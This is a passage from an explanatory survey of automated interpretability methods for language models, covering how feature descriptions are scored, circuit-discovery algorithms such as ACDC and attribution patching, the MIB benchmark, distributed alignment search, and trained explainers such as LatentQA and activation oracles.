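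In *detection*, a scoring model reads the description and a mixture of excerpts, and picks out the ones that should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the program marks the tokens that activate the feature in some excerpts and different tokens in others, and the scoring model identifies the excerpts with correct marks. A description such as "the word 'bank'" could do well on fuzzing but worse on detection if the feature activates only when the word refers to a river bank. Using both scores therefore helps show whether a description captures the right context as well as the right token.

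Both tests need only a few words of output per excerpt, while simulation needs a number for every token. The team estimated the cost of scoring with Llama 70B on 100 excerpts per feature, and compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 descriptions. The embedding method in the last row converts descriptions and excerpts into vectors and checks whether the vectors are close together.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
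|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

With only 81 descriptions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.60 could be due to chance, but the savings are clear. Writing the descriptions cost even less, about $200 for a million features, so scoring now makes up most of the search's cost.

The new scores still don't reliably detect descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group where several of these researchers worked, gave the example in July 2024 of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random excerpts without the feature rarely contain "stop". The scoring model can therefore reject them without checking for "don't" or "won't", and the description scores well. The group tried to make the test harder by using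 excerpts that activate similar features, but its method did not yet account for features that activate together.

Random excerpts also make detection scores look better than they would in ordinary use. If half of the test excerpts activate the feature, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and a description that lets a reader recognise 51% of activating excerpts and reject 99% of the others gives 0.75. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a typical feature below 0.01%. In a million ordinary excerpts, at most about 100 would activate the feature. The reader would find 51 of them and wrongly pick about 10,000 others, so only about one in 200 picks would be correct. Someone who wants to use the description to detect a rare behaviour needs a false positive rate far below 1%.

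A more direct check is to write new text that fits the description and run the subject model on it. Atkinson and Feucht describe one such method, SASC, which measures how many standard deviations the activation rises on such text. Its developers tested it on artificial units with known answers, and it recovered 88% of the answers, or about 67% when they added a lot of noise or restricted the text. The excerpts used in the test came from the same data set as the answers, which may have made the task easier. EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences for each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, and for a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the sentences activated the feature. The descriptions may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

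### Strong and weak activations

OpenAI's explainer received only the strongest activations, which can hide what a neuron or feature does the rest of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found much lower scores on random excerpts alone than on a mixture of top and random excerpts, although features from sparse autoencoders still did better than the alternatives.

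Paulo and colleagues varied the examples that the explainer saw and tested the resulting descriptions on more than 500 features. For each feature, they used 100 excerpts that activated it, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 that did not. Descriptions written from the strongest activations were short and specific. They were the best at rejecting excerpts that did not activate the feature, but they missed many weaker activations. Descriptions written from a broad sample of activations worked better across the range and were more accurate on average, but some were too vague to be useful.

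A system that uses only top examples to write and score descriptions would never detect this problem. Sampling more widely is an easy remedy, but it doesn't settle whether weak activations represent a fainter form of the same concept or noise that a good description should leave out. EleutherAI's researchers lean towards noise for some features, because they found weak activations less related to the feature's apparent meaning, especially in small dictionaries.

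The descriptions in the published sample vary in quality. "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another description scored 0.68 and 0.56. These lower scores were appropriate because it was vague, beginning "proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns.

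### Writing many descriptions and training on the best

When scoring takes less compute, it becomes practical to search for a good description by writing many for the same neuron and keeping the best. A team at Transluce, an interpretability start-up, used this search to train a specialised explainer. Language models first wrote candidate descriptions from excerpts that activate the neuron. A simulator then used each candidate to predict activations on new excerpts, and the team ranked the candidates by how well the predictions correlated with the neuron's actual activations. Finally, the team trained a new model on the top-ranked descriptions so that it could write good ones without the search. The model has only 8 billion parameters, but it wrote better descriptions than GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI.

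Selection error matters less for training than for reporting a score, because the luck varies from neuron to neuron and gives the new model no consistent pattern to learn. But the new model will learn any style of wording that consistently scores higher with the simulator, and only tests with people or a different simulator could reveal this. The new model still reads text with activations marked in it, while other explainers learn to read the activation vectors directly.

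### Describing effects on the output

All of these scores ask when a neuron or feature activates, and none of them asks what it does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues did define a score for this. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They compared this with the shift from replacing the activations with the neuron's average. The score, as Atkinson and Feucht set it out, is

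1 − (average shift with predicted activations)/(average shift with the mean activation).

If the shifts were 0.02 and 0.10, the score would be 0.8. A score of 0 means that replacing the neuron with a simulation based on the description works no better than replacing it with a constant. The team used ordinary correlation for most of its work because this test took a lot of compute, and found that correlation was a reasonable substitute. But the test only shows whether the simulator can imitate the neuron, and the explainer still wrote its description from the inputs.

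Some features are easier to explain when the explainer is shown their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a family of open language models, that activates on apparently unrelated function words and punctuation marks. Llama at first found no interesting pattern. The program then multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits, the scores of every possible next token. The result is the feature's direct contribution to each score. The tokens that gained most were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words. The feature activates wherever a pronoun for a woman is likely to come next, and it makes the model more likely to write one.

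This feature's effect can be described in a few words, but describing its inputs would require explaining when female pronouns are likely, which is much of what the model has learned about them. Paulo and colleagues argue that the advantage of describing effects will grow as models become more capable, because the computation leading to a feature will become harder to summarise while its effect may stay simple. A description of effects is also more useful to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

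The team scored these descriptions by letting the model write text twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. The *intervention score* is the average of

log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | normal text),

where a second language model supplies the probabilities. If the altered text makes the description twice as probable, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The comparison is fair only between changes of equal strength. A strong enough push will make any model repeat one word forever, and that behaviour is very easy to describe.

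In layer 32 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained sparse autoencoder had higher intervention scores than features from a randomly initialised one, and real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features that look meaningless from their inputs therefore have effects that are easy to describe, so a low fuzzing score alone is a poor reason to discard a feature. These results partly answer Huang and colleagues' causal objection, but they cover only one layer of one model. They also show only that strengthening a feature has a recognisable effect, not that the model relies on the feature for a particular task.

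### Good scores for models that have learned nothing

A control can also randomize the subject model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In many settings, the features got automatic interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well.

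This can happen even when the descriptions are accurate. A random transformer still receives a different vector for every token, and later activations probably still carry the token's identity because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder can then find a feature for the word "cat", and the description "the word 'cat'" will predict its activations well without explaining anything that training produced. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't guarantee that researchers have recovered features the model learned and computes with.

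They recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a randomised model alongside the trained one, and develop measures of how abstract a feature is. EleutherAI had already used a simple related test. For each feature that activates on only a few different tokens, it placed one of those tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still activated. If it did, the feature depended on the token and not on the context. A substantial share of features in GPT-2's early layers behaved this way. Removing them before averaging the scores would make the comparison with a random model more informative, but would also remove features that a trained model uses.

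Paulo and colleagues used a random autoencoder on a normally trained subject model, so their experiment does not address this objection. Addressing it would require comparing intervention scores between trained and random subject models.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Descriptions of features typically score well above the 2023 descriptions of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median accuracy of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, which it notes is similar to earlier results. More specific features generally had better descriptions. Much of the gain over 2023 comes from describing features instead of neurons. Paulo and colleagues scored both with the same methods and found that features did significantly better, even when they made the neurons sparser by keeping only the most active ones.

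Stronger explainers have brought smaller gains. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to descriptions written by a person. Asking Llama to reason step by step did not help significantly. The human comparison is weak evidence because, in EleutherAI's version of the test, one researcher described 35 features and was not always trying to maximise the scores. The website Neuronpedia still offers the 2023 method, and its *oai_token-act-pair* page lists recent descriptions from newer explainers such as GPT-4o.

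Progress is hard to track more precisely because the result depends on which score is used. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn to put the most important features first in the dictionary. The mean correlation was 0.74 for the first group of features and 0.57 for the last, but on fuzzing the same autoencoders did slightly worse than the alternative. Scores also depend on the model that does the scoring. For the same descriptions, Paulo and colleagues got higher simulation scores from Claude than from Llama, and lower fuzzing and detection scores from smaller models. The same accuracy may therefore mean different things in different papers.

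Some recent work uses automatic descriptions only as labels and gets its evidence from other tests. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar et al., 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. It looked for features that changed when a language model learned to use images and that activate more often on questions about spatial relations, then removed them one at a time. Removing the leading spatial features lowered accuracy on these questions by 6% to 31%, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5%. In PaliGemma 2, the largest drop came from removing a feature associated with "right side of". This drop is evidence that the model uses the feature for spatial questions, which a detection score for the feature's description could not provide.

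## Searching for the circuit behind a task

A description of a neuron or feature covers only one part of a model. To explain how the parts work together on a task, researchers look for a circuit, and since 2023 programs have done much of the searching. These programs treat the subject model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. An *edge* runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. As in path patching, a program can change what head 3.0 contributes to head 9.9 without changing what head 3.0 contributes to other nodes.

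The search looks for the smallest set of edges that preserves the model's behaviour on the task:

minimise |H| subject to D(G, H) ≤ ε.

G is the full graph, H is a subset of its edges, and |H| is the number of edges in H. D(G, H) measures how far the predictions of H differ from those of the full model, and ε is the largest difference the researcher will accept.

Each edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so n edges give 2ⁿ subsets. A program that tested a thousand subsets per second would need about 17 minutes for 20 edges and more than 36 million years for 60. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Practical methods can test only a tiny share of the subsets, and they differ mainly in how they choose which to test.

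### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the main algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with the full graph and deletes edges one at a time. The researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour and a matching set of altered prompts that don't. In the Greater-Than task, for example, a prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The altered prompt starts the war in 1501, which removes the reason to avoid low numbers.

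1. The program runs the model on the altered prompts and stores the activations.
2. It sorts the nodes from output to input and starts at the output. At each node it goes through the incoming edges, from later layers to earlier ones.
3. It cuts one edge provisionally. The node at the end of that edge now receives the stored activation from the altered prompt in place of the normal one. Edges that the program has already deleted also carry their stored values.
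4. It compares the new predictions with those of the full model. If the cut has increased the difference by less than a threshold τ, the program deletes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.
5. It moves to the next edge and stops when it has tested them all.

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities,

D(G‖H) = Σₜ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)],

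averaged over the prompts. Here p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability that the reduced graph gives to it. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 70%, "John" 10% and everything else 20%, and the first cut changes these to 60%, 20% and 20%. The divergence rises from 0 to

0.7 log(0.7/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) ≈ 0.039.

With τ = 0.05 the program deletes the edge, and with τ = 0.01 it keeps it. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. A hundred deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all pass at τ = 0.01, and together they would raise it to 0.9. Researchers therefore usually run ACDC at many thresholds and compare the resulting circuits.

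### Rediscovering published circuits

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. People had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the published circuit. On the names task, every head in one recovered circuit was also in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found.

The search was worse at finding components that work against the right answer, such as heads 10.7 and 11.10 on the names task. ACDC recovered such heads only at very small thresholds. It missed them altogether when it measured the logit difference, since removing a harmful head improves that score.

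Results also depended heavily on the replacement values. Two of the test models were tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from altered inputs. For real language models, the usual advice is to use activations from altered inputs, because zeros can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use.

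As a control, the researchers also ran the searches on networks with reset weights. All the methods were much better at matching trained networks than reset ones, which suggests that they were detecting something the model had learned. However, two older methods that the paper adapted for comparison could also find circuits that imitated a reset network fairly well, at least when the replacement values were zeros. ACDC seemed less prone to this error.

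Agreement with published circuits is imperfect evidence, because the people who found those circuits probably included unnecessary edges and missed necessary ones. ACDC outputs only a list of edges, so someone still has to work out what each part does. Haklay and colleagues give this job to an agent.

### Attribution patching

ACDC runs the model at least once for every edge, which is slow for GPT-2 small and impractical for much larger models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of cutting every edge from just three passes through the model. Their estimate for one edge is

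Δ̂ = (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e.

Here e is the activation that the edge carries on the normal prompt, and e′ is its value on the altered prompt. L is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, and ∂L/∂e is its gradient with respect to e. The formula multiplies the change in e by this gradient, treating L as linear between e and e′.

One forward pass on each prompt gives e and e′ for all edges. A single backward pass, which developers also use in training, then gives all the gradients. The program ranks the edges by the size of Δ̂ and keeps as many as the researcher wants. Researchers call this method edge attribution patching (EAP). ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues say. For GPT-2 small, ACDC needs more than 32,000 passes, compared with three for EAP.

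On two of three tasks, EAP beat ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found, but its estimates of individual edges' effects were poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. A method can still rank the important edges near the top when its estimates are inaccurate. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on what remains, which worked better than EAP alone.

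### Flat slopes and curved paths

Attribution patching fails most clearly where the slope is zero. For example, an edge might carry a single number a and add min(a, 1) to the logit difference, so raising a above 1 has no further effect. If a is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered prompt, replacing 3 with 0 lowers the logit difference by 1. But the slope at a = 3 is zero, so the estimated change is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and the program would discard an edge that matters.

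Hanna and colleagues deal with this by borrowing *integrated gradients*, a technique that averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. In the example, five evenly spaced points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.6. This is still short of the true effect of −1, but the edge no longer looks useless, and more points would bring the estimate closer. The general formula is

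Δ̂ = (e′ − e) · (1/m) Σₖ gₖ,

where gₖ is the gradient when the model runs on the k-th of m blends of the two prompts. Words cannot be blended, so the program mixes their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. The method, EAP-IG, needs gradients at each of the m points, and Hanna and colleagues found m = 5 sufficient.

Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence. On the unaltered run, the model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so every slope is zero and plain attribution patching cannot rank the edges.

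On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP, though exact activation patching sometimes did better than EAP-IG. Both approximate methods recovered most of the nodes in the reference circuits, even when the circuits they found differed in faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap with a known circuit cannot replace testing whether the new circuit is faithful.

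Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine the error of the straight-line estimate in more detail. If δ = e′ − e, the error is

true effect − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where H is now the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched neuron. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network from that point on was 2 to 66 times larger and almost unrelated to it. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

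They compute the quadratic term for the whole network instead, which takes one extra backward pass. If this term is large compared with Δ̂, the program marks the estimate as unreliable and corrects it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the path into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients at that scale would take about 25 days of GPU time per task.

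### When two connections do the same job

More accurate estimates of single edges don't help if the edges can replace one another. Suppose the Name Mover Heads receive information about which name is repeated through both edge A and edge B, and either edge is enough. The divergence is 0 if at least one edge remains and 1 if both are removed, and τ = 0.1.

If ACDC tests A first, the divergence stays at 0 and the program deletes A. When it then tests B, the divergence rises to 1, so it keeps B and the circuit is {B}. If it tests B first, the circuit is {A}. The two circuits are equally faithful and equally small, so a complexity penalty can't favour either one. Neither circuit shows that the model has two routes. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used would detect the omission, because disabling B stops the circuit {B} from performing the task, while the full model can still perform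 it using A.

A method that scores each edge separately may instead wrongly discard both A and B, because cutting either one alone has no effect and so both rank last. Patching in the other direction would identify both, because restoring either edge in the altered run brings the behaviour back.

This problem has also occurred in practice: the order of the tests changed the result in one of the ACDC experiments. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery is that one behaviour may have several distinct circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that the effect of changing one pathway into a component can depend on another pathway into the same component.

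*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly the backup heads can distort the scores in GPT-2 small. These heads take over when the Name Mover Heads are disabled. Ordinary patching scored the Name Mover Heads at 0.14 and the backups at 0.74, which reverses their normal importance. When the researchers held randomly chosen later components at their normal values during each patch, so that these could not compensate, the scores became 1.16 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.60 for the backups.

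Holding B at its normal value would not help with the invented pair, because B is already active and is enough on its own. The program has to cut A and B together, so JuntaLearner, the search algorithm from the same paper, patches random sets of heads. Each head has an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to be included, and gradient descent raises this number for heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large, to reveal effects that appear only when several heads change at once, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest.

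Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations have this property. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm fitted different parts of it.

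Part of this ambiguity comes from asking for the smallest circuit. Searching for every edge that can carry the information gives {A, B} in any order of testing, but the resulting circuit is larger. Even a complete list of edges can have several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the explanation predicts the model's behaviour and shows how to change it. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, but someone who removed only B to disable the behaviour would find that the model can still perform the task through A.

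### Why no program guarantees the smallest circuit

The order of the tests can also affect the size of the circuit. Suppose that A suffices alone, and that B and C suffice only together. If ACDC tests A first, it deletes A and must then keep both B and C. If it tests B first, it deletes B and C and keeps A. The circuit {B, C} is twice as large as necessary, but no single deletion would make it smaller without breaking it.

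A program can easily find a circuit from which no single edge can be removed. It goes through the edges, deletes the first one the circuit doesn't need, and starts again, stopping when every remaining edge is needed. With n edges, this takes at most n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 210 for 20 edges. Finding the smallest circuit may require considering a large share of the roughly one million subsets of those 20 edges.

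In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a better algorithm could avoid this. They proved that many versions of the problem are *intractable* even for multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. This means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. Many versions stay intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, and often even when an approximate answer is enough. Some less demanding questions about circuits do have efficient algorithms.

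These results are about the hardest cases. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, so ACDC may still do well on GPT-2 small. But the results mean that researchers have to test experimentally how well a search method works.

### Rankings on a shared benchmark

The main comparison of this kind is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built from four tasks: the names task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, plus one small model that the team trained to contain a known circuit. Methods return circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so a lucky choice of threshold cannot decide the ranking. The faithfulness of each circuit C is

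f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)]/[m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

The benchmark summarises these values in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task. It is the average of f over circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely circuits match the model's behaviour. It is the average of |1 − f|, and 0 is best. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5.

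The table gives CMD for two models. The last column is for the model with the known circuit. It shows how often a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so higher is better in that column.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
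| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the benchmark, though several other methods came close. These methods scored almost the same on GPT-2 small, which is a reason not to judge methods on that model alone. Exact patching did well on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, did worse than its own approximations elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the gap. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, so it can misjudge the effect of changing many edges together. Its approximations share this weakness, so the weakness can't fully explain the gap.

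A high CPR can be misleading. On the names task in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG with blended inputs scored 3.20, meaning its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. These circuits probably leave out components that weaken the full model's preference for the right name, so they explain the model poorly even though they do the task well.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes other researchers' attempts to improve on these results. Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores from several existing methods and raised CPR on the names task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Another resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. This is a sensible defence against selection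 error, and the method achieved some of the lowest CMD scores. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure.

MIB was still a standard point of comparison in 2026. Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise its averages for giving circuits with 1% to 2% of the components no more weight than circuits with 50% to 51%, even though the purpose is to find small circuits. They add two measures. The first is how much performance the model loses when the circuit itself is patched. The second subtracts the average damage to other tasks from that loss, because a head that every task needs is a poor explanation of any one of them. On MIB's public test data, their method, JuntaLearner, beat the published circuits of a recent rival, Matryoshka Attribution, on both new measures and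 on CMD. The CMD result is more independent evidence because the team also designed the two new measures.

The small number of tasks is harder to fix. *CircuitKIT* (2026) argues that circuit discovery has largely been confined to a few standard tasks because it needs matched pairs of normal and altered prompts, and offers templates that build these pairs from a user's own data. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2026) optimises the circuit as a whole without specially designed altered prompts, and reports smaller and more faithful circuits than recent methods on the names and Greater-Than tasks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tries to avoid repeating the search for every task by training a second network on models with labelled circuits, then using it to predict circuits in models it has not seen. Early results are competitive with methods that start afresh each time, though the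 paper doesn't claim to beat them.

### Starting from a proposed algorithm

A circuit shows which components matter but not what they compute. A researcher can also start with a proposed algorithm and search for where the network carries it out. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) does this search by gradient descent.

To add 17 and 25 by the school method, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries 1 and then adds the tens. This algorithm has a variable for the carry, which is 1 here and 0 for 30 + 47. Setting the carry to 0 changes the answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32. If a language model uses the same algorithm, copying its representation of the carry from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should also change its answer to 32.

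The carry may not have a neuron of its own. If the model stores it in the sum of two neurons, replacing only one of them changes half of the carry and disturbs whatever else that neuron represents. DAS therefore learns a rotation R of the activation vector, which turns a combination of neurons into a single coordinate. It replaces the activation h₁ from 17 + 25 with

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − s) ⊙ Rh₁ + s ⊙ Rh₂],

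where h₂ is the activation from 30 + 47. The vector s has a 1 for each coordinate that should hold the carry and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Rᵀ rotates the result back, and the model continues from h′. Training adjusts R until the model's answers match those of the algorithm as often as possible. The share of matching answers on pairs of test inputs is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

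On MIB, DAS found the carry in Llama-3.1 8B with 65% accuracy in the best layer and 54% on average across layers. In Gemma-2 2B, the figures were 35% and 31%. DAS did much better on multiple-choice questions, where the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then fetches its letter. It located the position in Gemma-2 2B with 93% accuracy in the best layer. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may not use a carry, or it may store the carry at a token that the search did not examine or in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

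DAS generally did best among the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared. It has an advantage because it trains directions specifically for the proposed variable, while a sparse autoencoder has to find its features without knowing what the researcher will look for. Still, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary neurons they were meant to improve on. The researcher also has to supply the algorithm, because such a search cannot discover one that nobody has specified, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes.

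### When the mapping can fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, but any reversible mapping between the activations and a set of coordinates would allow the same experiment. A more flexible mapping might find a carry that a rotation misses. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The non-linear representation dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can align any neural network with any algorithm.

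The arithmetic example illustrates why. Suppose that every sum produces a different activation. A flexible enough mapping can then assign the right carry to each activation, like a lookup table, even if the model never computes a carry. When the experiment changes the carry for 17 + 25 to 0, the reverse mapping can return an activation that makes the model answer 32. The test succeeds, but the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

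Sutter and colleagues also showed this on language models with random weights. These models can't do the names task, but the researchers found mappings that aligned them with an algorithm for it at 100% accuracy. As with the automatic scores for features of random transformers, a perfect result was not evidence that the model had learned anything.

The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the mapping. A rotation has far less freedom to act as a lookup table, so a high score on new inputs is more informative. But choosing a rotation assumes that models represent variables as directions in their activations. DAS will miss any variables that a model stores differently, and relaxing the restriction to find them makes the score less informative. Researchers cannot use the test to decide how much flexibility to allow, just as they could not use the data to set the penalty β on complexity.

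The 2025 shared task provides some evidence about modestly flexible mappings. One team extended DAS with non-linear functions and tried to locate a city's continent, country and language in Llama-3.1 8B. Ordinary DAS averaged 75%, 58% and 63% across layers. A version with a small neural network in its mapping reached 83%, 70% and 72%, but a much simpler non-linear version did about as well, at 84%, 70% and 72%. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. Arad and colleagues ask for further controls before anyone concludes that these mappings have found variables the model uses. An obvious control is to train the same mapping on a copy of the model with random weights and measure how much of the score remains.

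## Models trained to write explanations

The searches described so far start again for every neuron, feature or task. Another approach pays most of the cost once: researchers train an explainer that receives part of the subject model's internals and writes an explanation straight away. A search looks for the best-scoring explanation E of each activation or feature v separately, while training looks for a single set of weights θ that makes good explanations probable across n examples:

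θ′ ∈ argmin { −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(Eᵢ | vᵢ, θ) }.

Here Eᵢ is an explanation of vᵢ that the researchers already trust. Once trained, the explainer writes an explanation of a new v without generating and scoring candidates.

If a search takes s GPU hours per explanation, and an explainer takes F to train and t per use, training an explainer uses less compute once someone needs more than F/(s − t) explanations. F can be modest. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues needed 10 GPU hours for a subject model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. An explainer can also be reused on related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that one kind still works, with little loss, on lightly fine-tuned versions of its subject model.

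Searches and trained explainers make different kinds of error. A search compares each candidate explanation with the subject model's behaviour, so the one it selects has a score, although luck inflates that score. A trained explainer returns an untested answer. If its training examples did not prepare it for some class of activations, it may be wrong about all of them, and asking again won't necessarily reveal this. Researchers could score its answers afterwards, but scoring takes most of the compute used in a search.

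### Answering questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. Two earlier methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, inserted activations into a copy of the model that hadn't been trained for this task and prompted it to describe them. This was unreliable because a model's early layers don't normally receive vectors from its middle layers.

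Pan and colleagues trained the copy to handle such vectors. They take activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, insert them into the copy's lowest layer and add a question. To produce examples with known answers, they put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?". A second language model then wrote questions and answers about the result. One answer, for example, is that the assistant will speak like a pirate. The version of *LatentQA* published in 2026 uses 16,732 such examples.

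If the explainer always received the activations at the instruction, it could simply repeat the instruction's words, which those activations still carry. For some examples, the team therefore supplied only the activations at the question about the sky, into which attention has already copied some information about the pirate.

In the main test, a hidden prompt told the subject model to pretend to be a famous person. The explainer received only the activations at the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the whole conversation, including the replies. When all 25 candidates were scientists, the explainer identified the right one 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4. With an easier list, the difference was 2.7 points.

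Karvonen and colleagues widened the training to about a million examples. Their *activation oracles* also learn to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive, and to predict the words before or after the activations they receive. The prediction task needs no labels, so any body of text can supply examples. To insert an activation v at a placeholder whose own activation is h, the program computes

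h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This scales v to the length of h, so vectors from different layers end up the same length. Increasing the variety of examples improved results, as did increasing their number. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, using 60% of them for the prediction task improved most results.

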